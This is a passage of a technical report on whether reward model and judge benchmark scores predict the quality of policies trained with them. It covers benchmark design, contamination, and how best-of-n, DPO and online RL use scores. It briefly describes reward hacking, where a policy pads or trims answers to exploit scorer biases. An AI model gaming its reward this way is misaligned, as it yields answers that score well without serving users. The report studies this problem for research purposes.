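# Whether reward model and judge benchmark scores predict the quality of the resulting policy

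## Background: reward models, judges and the policies they shape

A reward model gives a language model's response a numerical score meant to reflect its quality. A judge is a language model that grades or compares responses in writing. In this report, "scorer" means either one when the difference does not matter. Developers use scorers to improve other language models, and often choose a scorer by its rank on a benchmark that measures how often it picks the better of several responses.

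Picking the better response is related to improving a language model, but it is a different task. Whether a high benchmark score leads to a better model has to be tested, and the answer seems to depend a good deal on how developers use the reward model or judge.

### Policies, and why they need a stand-in for human judgement

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained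 further after pretraining, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Researchers call that further training post-training and the model being improved the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL). For each prompt $x$, the policy defines a distribution over responses, giving each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Improving a policy means moving probability from worse responses to better ones.

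One way to do this is to have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good answers are expensive to collect and that qualities like tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

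Even comparisons become too expensive at the scale of RL training, because the policy generates new responses throughout. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 31,000 prompts in its RL stage. Having people read each response as it appears would also be very slow. So developers collect a limited set of comparisons, fit a scorer to them, and use it to rate all other responses.

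### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is trained on prompts, each with two responses and a label for the preferred one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

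To learn from such a label, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

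$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher than the other answer, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training more strongly raises that answer's score relative to the other's.

These formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The loss also compares only responses to the same prompt.

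The reward model is usually an adapted language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. *RRC* (2026) calls this type "discriminative", and another common name is "scalar reward model". Such models take little compute to run, but as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, they don't explain why one response beat another.

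### How a judge differs

A judge still generates text. It receives instructions, the user's prompt and one or more responses, and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge must compare two answers, briefly explain its comparison and finish with A, B or C, where C means a tie. It must also ignore the order and length of the answers. An off-the-shelf language model can do this without any preference training, although some developers fine-tune models for judging.

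The judge's verdict has to be converted to a number before it can be used in training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common method that uses a rubric in which each criterion has a weight $w$. The judge outputs True or False for each criterion, and the response earns $w$ for True and nothing for False. A judge that supplies the reward this way is also called a generative reward model.

According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), frontier post-training now relies on judges and generative reward models. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V4 has replaced scalar reward models with a rubric-guided generative one, in which the policy itself acts as the judge. Results about scalar reward models may not carry over to judges.

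### Three uses of a scorer

The simplest use is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the scorer rates each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling does not change the policy's weights. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore class it as a way to use more computation at inference time, and they set $n$ to 16 in their experiments. The scorer can only choose among responses that the policy already produces.

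Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does change the weights. It trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. People can label the pairs, but so can a scorer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from a small Meta chat model. For each prompt, the response with the highest score became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. DPO then minimises:

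$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each log ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to that copy. The loss falls when the chosen response's log ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. The scorer is not used again once the pairs exist.

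Online RL uses the scorer throughout training. The policy generates new responses, the scorer rates them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Responses from the policy being trained are called on-policy responses.

The danger is that the scorer is only an approximation. A policy that chases its ratings without limit can end up with responses that score well and are not good, a failure known as overoptimization or reward hacking. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

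$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the policy and the starting model are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely have written. If every response the policy gives is ten times as probable as it was at the start, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lambert notes that many training setups for reasoning models leave out the KL penalty.

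DPO comes from this same objective, and Liu and colleagues go through the derivation. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when you subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss.

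Three online RL algorithms come up repeatedly in the evidence: PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Each computes an advantage for every response, which is how much better the response scored than expected. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward. It also clips its updates, so that a response's probability gains nothing from moving more than a set distance in one round.
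- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the average of the others.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping and does without the value function.

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The RLOO advantages are about −2.7, 0, 0 and 2.7. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is about 1.4, so its advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Both algorithms push the policy towards the last response and away from the first.

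### Pairwise accuracy and the cost of the real test

The most common way to test a scorer is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the scorer prefers the response labelled better. Here is a made-up example with four pairs.

| Pair | Score of the response labelled better | Score of the other response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | right |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | right |
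| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | wrong |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | right |

The scorer puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%. Random guessing would give about 50%. Pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores, so pair 4, which is right by a tenth of a point, counts as much as pair 1. When the labels come from human votes, ties need some rule, and Frick and colleagues leave them out.

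Pairwise accuracy is a proxy for the real test, which is to train a policy with each scorer and see which policy turns out best. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test of a reward model but "prohibitively expensive", and they limited their own experiment to nine reward models because of the cost. Each scorer needs its own training run, followed by an evaluation of the resulting policy. Lambert reports that a single experimental run in research on scaling RL can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Even at the low end, comparing twenty scorers would take 200,000 GPU-hours with only one learning rate tried for each. Smaller academic runs use far less compute, but they still add up. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling and only 17 with PPO.

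A benchmark can test a reward model or judge without training a policy, because the responses and labels already exist and the model only has to rate the responses. RewardBench 2, built by Malik and colleagues, has just 1,865 prompts. They think a good benchmark should predict how a reward model will perform in use, so that researchers don't have to train a policy to find out.

### Three claims about what the score predicts

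Benchmark scores may not predict policy quality, because a benchmark tests the scorer on one collection of responses and optimization then changes which responses the policy writes. Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy on held-out pairs therefore cannot guarantee a good result. Training moves the policy towards responses that the scorer rates highly, including some that it overrates, and these may be rare or absent in the data used to measure accuracy. A scorer could be right on 90% of benchmark pairs and still misjudge the responses that the policy learns to write. A less accurate scorer could also produce a good policy, since errors on responses that the policy never writes do little harm.

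It also matters how studies measure policy quality. Some use votes from people, some use tests with known answers, and simulations use a second reward model that stands in for the true preference. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the quality of judges' verdicts separately from the performance of a policy trained on them.

With that settled for a given study, "the benchmark predicts policy quality" can still mean any of three things:

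1. Across all scorers, from very weak to very strong, a higher benchmark score goes with a better policy.
2. Among the best scorers, a higher benchmark score still goes with a better policy.
3. Taking the scorer at the top of the leaderboard is a good decision.

The claim about all scorers is the easiest to support. A scorer that performs close to random guessing will usually produce a poor policy, so a few very bad scorers in the sample can create a strong correlation almost by themselves.

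Developers rarely choose between a terrible scorer and an excellent one, so whether a benchmark predicts policy quality among the best scorers matters more to them than whether it does so across all scorers. Suppose ten scorers have accuracies between 50% and 90%, and policy quality rises until accuracy reaches 70% and then stays flat. The correlation across all ten is high, but above 70%, accuracy doesn't predict policy quality. Frick and colleagues even found a negative correlation among top reward models between scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, and the quality of the trained policies.

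The claim about the leaderboard concerns a single choice in a particular training setup, so it depends on how much worse a wrong choice would make the policy. If the top five scorers all lead to equally good policies, picking the first does no harm, even though the benchmark cannot rank the five. But the benchmark may be accurate about scorers on average while its top entry suits your policy badly. Malik and colleagues warn about this case for PPO. They advise copying the recipe behind the top reward model to train a new one within your own setup, instead of using the published model as it is.

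## How benchmarks score reward models and judges

Anyone who builds a benchmark for scorers has to choose which responses the scorer will compare and decide which of them is right. The same scorer can get very different marks depending on these choices.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Much of it is now too easy for stronger reward models, but later benchmarks still draw on its design. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added subtle errors and deliberate changes of style. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on difficult questions with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues) followed in 2025.

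| Benchmark | Size | What the scorer compares | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs, plus older test sets at half weight | one better and one worse response | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | three correct and three wrong responses, in matching styles | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | one correct and one wrong response, in both orders | 50% for a reward model, 25% for a judge that flips a coin each time |
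| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | one correct and three wrong responses, except in the "ties" domain | 25% |

### Where the wrong responses come from

RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model prefers the "chosen" response to a prompt over the "rejected" one. In the chat section, the two responses often come from models of very different strength, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the small, early chat model Alpaca 7B. The hard chat section includes rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different prompt. In the safety section, the right choice is usually a refusal, except on 250 prompts that only sound dangerous. The reasoning section pairs working code with buggy code, and correct mathematical solutions with faulty ones.

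The easy pairs gave little information about good reward models even when the benchmark came out. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model in the original paper, scored 96.9% on chat but 76.8% on hard chat.

Liu, Yao and colleagues noted that when a strong model writes the right response and a weak model writes the wrong one, a reward model can pick the right response by recognising the strong model's style, without checking the content. So they had GPT-4o write both responses for about 79% of their prompts, and used a second model only to write harmful answers to dangerous requests. In one pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

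RM-Bench measures this effect by presenting each correct and each wrong response in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. That makes nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones the correct response is the longer or more formatted of the two, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong response is. Here are the accuracies of three models:

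| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 tested, but it scored below chance on the hard comparisons and got only 28.4% of the hard maths ones right. SOLAR and Tülu have almost the same average, but Tülu favours long, formatted answers, while SOLAR seems to lean towards short ones. The averages don't show that a policy could raise its reward by padding its answers if trained on Tülu's scores, or by cutting them if trained on SOLAR's.

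Judges can also favor longer answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a rephrased copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also took both responses in each pair from one model. They sampled several GPT-4o responses to each question and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on these pairs, but only 44.8% on pairs made from its own responses. GPT-4o didn't show the same drop (56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's), so Claude's mistakes may just be harder to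 spot. Still, Claude's result is a reason for caution when the policy acts as its own judge during training.

The order of the responses can also change a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. JudgeBench therefore shows a judge each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that always picked the first response would score zero, and one that flipped a coin would score 25%, because it would have to be right twice. This scoring helps explain why PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge, got just 13%. A reward model rates each response separately, so order can't affect it, and it can get 50% by guessing, which gives reward models an advantage at the low end of the scale.

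A judge's score also depends on its prompt. GPT-4o got 50.9% on JudgeBench when Tan and colleagues asked it only to pick the better response, and 56.6% when they told it to write its own answer before analysing both responses.

### How one RewardBench 2 item is made

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased conversations collected by WildChat, a project that records chatbot use with the users' consent. One user, for example, asked a chatbot, "What's the root meaning of politics".

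They then added an instruction to put an emoji at the end of every sentence. They checked by hand that such instructions suited the question, since a rule about variable names, for example, only makes sense for code. Next they sampled all four responses for each item of this kind from the same strong model. Otherwise, a scorer might have to choose between a good answer that breaks the rule and a poor one that follows it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

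A short program checked which responses followed the rule. One that passed became the correct response, and three that failed became the wrong ones. The researchers then checked by hand that following the rule hadn't spoiled the correct response.

A reward model scores the four responses separately and gets the item right if the correct one scores highest. A judge can either see all four together and pick the best, or rate each one from 1 to 10. Judges often give several responses the same rating, and a two-way tie for first place earns half a point. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and reported whichever gave the judge the better result.

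A program can't check most other kinds of response. In the maths domain, the researchers took the most common answer among several models' responses as correct, then verified every item by hand. In the factuality domain, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses to each item, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked these labels. If GPT-4o and Claude make the same factual error, the label could be wrong, and a judge that makes the same error would get credit for it.

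Safety labels also reflect a view of what a model should do. In one item, the correct response is to refuse to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun. A developer who wants the model to help with this has no reason to worry about a scorer that gets the item wrong.

A modern policy would rarely write some of the benchmark's wrong responses. Most recent models refuse harmful requests properly, so Malik and colleagues had to collect bad safety responses by using a wider range of models, including deliberately unsafe ones, and prompts designed to break a model's safeguards. In the factuality domain, they told models to insert subtle errors into some responses. Reward models caught these inserted errors more easily than natural ones. A policy in training makes natural errors, so the benchmark is probably a bit easier than scoring that policy's responses.

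Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A benchmark made up only of Llama responses could therefore distort comparisons between reward models built on Llama and those built on other models, so most of the domains use responses from a variety of models.

The final score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (whether a response answers the question asked) and ties (prompts with several correct answers). Maths has 183 prompts and focus has 495, so one maths prompt counts 2.7 times as much as one focus prompt.

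Picking the correct response out of four is harder than picking it out of two. Suppose a scorer has a 90% chance of ranking the correct response above any given wrong one. If the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the correct response only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). In practice the comparisons are related, so the figure would usually be between 73% and 90%.

### Agreement with people

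Many prompts have no correct answer to check, so researchers compare scorers' judgments with people's. Zheng and colleagues built two such tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the team collected about 3,000 expert votes on models' answers to them. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own question, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors cast about 30,000 votes in the first month. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

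GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, although agreement between people is often treated as a ceiling for judges. This is possible because people depart from the majority view on different questions. If each voter independently sides with the majority 90% of the time, two voters agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a single voter 90% of the time. The ceiling for a judge is therefore higher than the rate at which people agree with each other.

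The ceiling also varies between tests, so an accuracy of 70% could be close to the best possible result on one test and poor on another. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling at 60% to 70% for some older preference datasets, because the annotators disagreed so often. People agreed closely in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the 54 judge models it tested made its top tier for human-like agreement, including Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model.

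Agreement also depends on the difference in quality between the models being compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close, and almost always when one was much better. Responses sampled from a single policy are probably more like those from two close models, so a high average agreement may overstate how well a judge can pick the better one.

A judge can be unreliable on single comparisons and still rank models correctly, because random errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, and a judge agrees with them 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge will prefer A in 58% of comparisons ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). Over a thousand comparisons, it will almost certainly rank A first.

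*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems, using about 4,000 comparisons per judge. Agreement on single verdicts was weak, with a median kappa of 0.22. Two of the judges still ranked all but 2 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did. But another judge got 15 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order from people, so disagreements on single verdicts don't always average out in the ranking.

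*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found a similar split. All three judges ranked three experimental settings in the same order as the human annotators, but their scores on individual cases correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human scores were an unreliable reference, since the annotators hardly agreed with each other on some criteria. Matching the human order also isn't very strong evidence of agreement, because three settings can be ordered in only six ways.

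If a judge's errors are all biased in the same direction, more comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, language-model judges agreed with people on individual results about as well as in earlier work, but they ranked every search system built on a language model above reference systems that should have ranked higher.

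For training, a judge's individual verdicts matter more than its ranking of models, because the policy learns from scores on different responses to the same prompt. A judge can rank nine systems well without scoring those responses very accurately.

### Where scores stand

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with 84.1%. The best judge, an LMUnit model built on Qwen2.5 72B, scored 82.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 got 76.5%. The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

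The top reward model overall did not lead in every domain. It scored 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instructions, and its 77.6% in maths was below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 89.8%. Someone training a policy for maths might do better to compare reward models by their maths scores than by their averages.

By 2026, strong judges were getting very similar scores on several tests. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared judges built on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models. Leaving out the small ones, nine judges scored:

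- between 90.1% and 93.4% on RewardBench 2, turned into pairs
- between 75.9% and 79.9% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences
- between 62.7% and 69.8% on the human-preference part of PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last of the nine on RewardBench 2 and first on PPE. It scored 90.1% on pairs, compared with 79.5% in the earlier table, which suggests how much easier it is to choose between two responses than among four. The two figures come from different setups, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

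The scores may bunch together for different reasons on RewardBench 2 and PPE. Judges have little room left to improve on the RewardBench 2 pairs. PPE scores are much lower, but disagreement between voters could be limiting them, since they fall in the same range as the ceiling that Lambert and colleagues gave for older preference data.

Small gaps in score also mean little statistically. If the paired version of RewardBench 2 has one pair per prompt, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so judges next to each other in the ranking could easily swap places on a new set of prompts. JudgeBench is much smaller, so its margin is about 5 points. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested on it scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, which is close to a tie.

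### How a leaderboard can lose its meaning

A leaderboard is misleading if the reward models or judges it ranks have trained on the test data, a problem called contamination. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists contamination among the main weaknesses of existing benchmarks. Researchers can detect it by searching training prompts for runs of eight words that also appear in the test. Lambert reports that this method found prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. The method can easily miss less exact copies, such as a maths problem with the numbers changed.

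The best model scored 97% on the maths and code pairs in RewardBench's reasoning section. Tan and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the dataset behind the maths pairs. The top reward models scored only 64% on JudgeBench, but that drop doesn't prove contamination, since JudgeBench's questions are harder by design.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of overlap more directly in *Skywork-Reward*. They removed about 5,000 training prompts that might overlap with RewardBench and retrained their models, and the scores went up. Overlap was therefore probably not the reason their models ranked near the top, though this result covers only one family of reward models.

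A second problem is that some benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that researchers run on finished policies. RewardBench and RM-Bench both use prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat test, and RM-Bench also uses problems from MATH. A reward model trained on the MATH problems could score well on RM-Bench and also be good at picking correct answers when researchers test the policy on MATH. RM-Bench would then seem to predict policy quality, but the result might not hold for new maths problems.

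Malik and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by comparing their prompts with twenty common policy tests and making sure that none overlapped. This protection will weaken over time, since prompts are no longer unseen once someone publishes them.

Developers can also tune a scorer to a benchmark without training on it, for example by making many versions and keeping the one that scores highest. If twenty versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of one point, the version they kept would look almost two points better than it was.

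The choice of training data can have a similar effect. Liu, Zeng and colleagues built a set of about 80,000 preference pairs, weighted heavily towards maths and code, with extra pairs for refusals and for well-written answers that contain mistakes. RewardBench tests much the same skills, and the team used it to validate their methods. In October 2024 their two models ranked first and seventh on the benchmark. A high score then partly reflects how closely the training data match the test, though these may well be good skills for a reward model to learn. Other developers later used the same data, so leading models may have similar strengths and weaknesses.

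Malik and colleagues looked for signs of tuning by comparing models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 reward models the team had trained itself, but were less correlated across other developers' models. The team interpreted this difference as potential "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 17 models include three that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped labels, which scored between 6% and 42% on RewardBench 2. Including such bad models raises the correlation. Without them, the correlation is about 0.90, based on the published scores of the other 14. Other developers mostly release models that work reasonably well, so their scores cover a narrower range, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had tuned anything. Malik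 and colleagues also don't give a figure for the outside models, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to metric capture rather than the narrower range. A fairer test would compare the outside models with untuned ones that have a similar range of scores.

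## What best-of-n, DPO and online RL each take from the scores

Benchmarks mostly record which response a scorer ranks highest. Best-of-n sampling, DPO and online RL use different information from the same scores, so two scorers with equal benchmark results can produce quite different policies, even if nobody tuned either one to the benchmark.

A made-up example shows how. A policy writes four responses to one prompt, and four scorers rate them:

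| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Scorer P | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6 of 6 |
| Scorer Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Scorer R | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Scorer T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6, with 2 ties |

P has a pairwise accuracy of 100%, although its neighbouring scores differ by only 0.01. Q and R both have 83%, because Q reverses the two best responses and R reverses the two in the middle. T works like a judge that can only output pass or fail. Its accuracy is 67% if ties count as errors, 83% if they count as half correct and 100% if the benchmark leaves them out.

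### Best-of-n uses only the winner

In best-of-4 sampling, P and R both pick A, which has a quality of 0.9, and Q picks B, which has 0.7. T ties A and B for first place, so breaking the tie at random gives an average quality of 0.8. Choosing among all four at random would give an average of 0.6.

Best-of-n uses the scores only to pick the highest-scoring sample. You could double P's scores, square them or replace them with ranks, and best-of-4 would still return A. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-n, since it orders any set of samples exactly as true quality does.

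When pairwise accuracy is below 100%, the result of best-of-$n$ depends on which responses are misranked. If the policy wrote only two of these four responses, with every pair equally likely, Q and R would do equally well, because each gets one pair in six wrong and loses 0.2 in quality when it does. With all four responses available, Q's error lowers the quality of the chosen response by 0.2 every time, while R's has no effect. A larger $n$ gives more strong responses to choose from, so errors in ranking the best ones matter more. The four-way format of RewardBench 2 is closer to best-of-$n$ than a pairwise test is, if its responses resemble the policy's own.

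Some training methods also use only the top-scoring response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes one called RAFT, which samples $k$ responses and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest score. P and R would give RAFT the same training example here.

### DPO uses labels without margins

DPO uses only the scorer's labels, so a pair that P separates by 0.01 enters the loss the same way as a pair that R separates by 0.8.

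DPO does give some pairs more weight than others, but the weights come from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that each pair's contribution to the gradient includes the factor

$$\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

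At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so this factor is 0.5 for every pair. It shrinks as the policy learns to favour the chosen response. A wrongly labelled pair that conflicts with the rest of the data may keep a large weight because the policy never learns to fit it.

The quality of the labels depends on how developers pick the pairs. Here is the share of wrong labels under three rules:

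| Scorer | Highest score against lowest | Highest score against a random other | All six pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | none | none | none |
| Q | none | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| R | none | none | 1 in 6 |
| T | none | 1 in 6 | none |

If developers use all six pairs, the share of correct labels equals pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses. If they instead pair the highest-scoring response with a random other one, much as Frick and colleagues did, Q does much worse than R, because Q's error involves the response it scores highest.

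Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored gives a correct label for all four scorers, but the policy can't learn the same thing from every pair. P and R produce the pair A over D, while Q produces B over D, which gives the policy no information about whether A is better than B.

### PPO and RLOO use the size of the gaps

Online RL turns every score into an advantage, so the distances between scores start to matter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an RLOO advantage equals the score's distance from the whole group's average, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ responses (4/3 for a group of four).

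| Scores from | RLOO advantages of A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.40, 0.13, −0.13, −0.40 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| P | 0.020, 0.007, −0.007, −0.020 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Q | 0.17, 0.57, −0.23, −0.50 | 0.41, 1.40, −0.58, −1.24 |
| R | 0.60, −0.20, 0.07, −0.47 | 1.52, −0.51, 0.17, −1.18 |
| T | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |

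Under RLOO, P moves the policy in the right direction but only slightly, because its advantage for A is a thirtieth of R's. R's mistake, which did no harm in best-of-4, now moves the policy away from B, a better-than-average response, and slightly towards C. PPO's numbers would differ because it takes the expected score from a value function, but it also uses differences between scores.

The KL penalty makes the scale of the scores important. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty from each response's score. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy then multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales, so what counts is the size of the score gaps relative to $\beta$. Suppose the starting policy writes each of the four responses 25% of the time, for an average quality of 0.60, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policies under the four scorers then have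 these average qualities:

- P: 0.62
- Q: 0.71
- T: 0.80
- R: 0.89

P, the only scorer with perfect accuracy, gives the worst policy because its scores are too close together for a penalty of 0.1. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.005 raises its result to 0.87 without changing its ordering. A fair comparison of scorers in PPO or RLOO therefore has to put their scores on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues do, or tune $\beta$ separately for each one.

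Without a KL penalty, a higher learning rate can make up for scores that are uniformly close together. It helps less when a scorer separates responses well on some prompts and barely at all on others, because the prompts with wide score gaps dominate the updates. Razin and colleagues also prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the scorer is.

### GRPO rescales the gaps, including the noise

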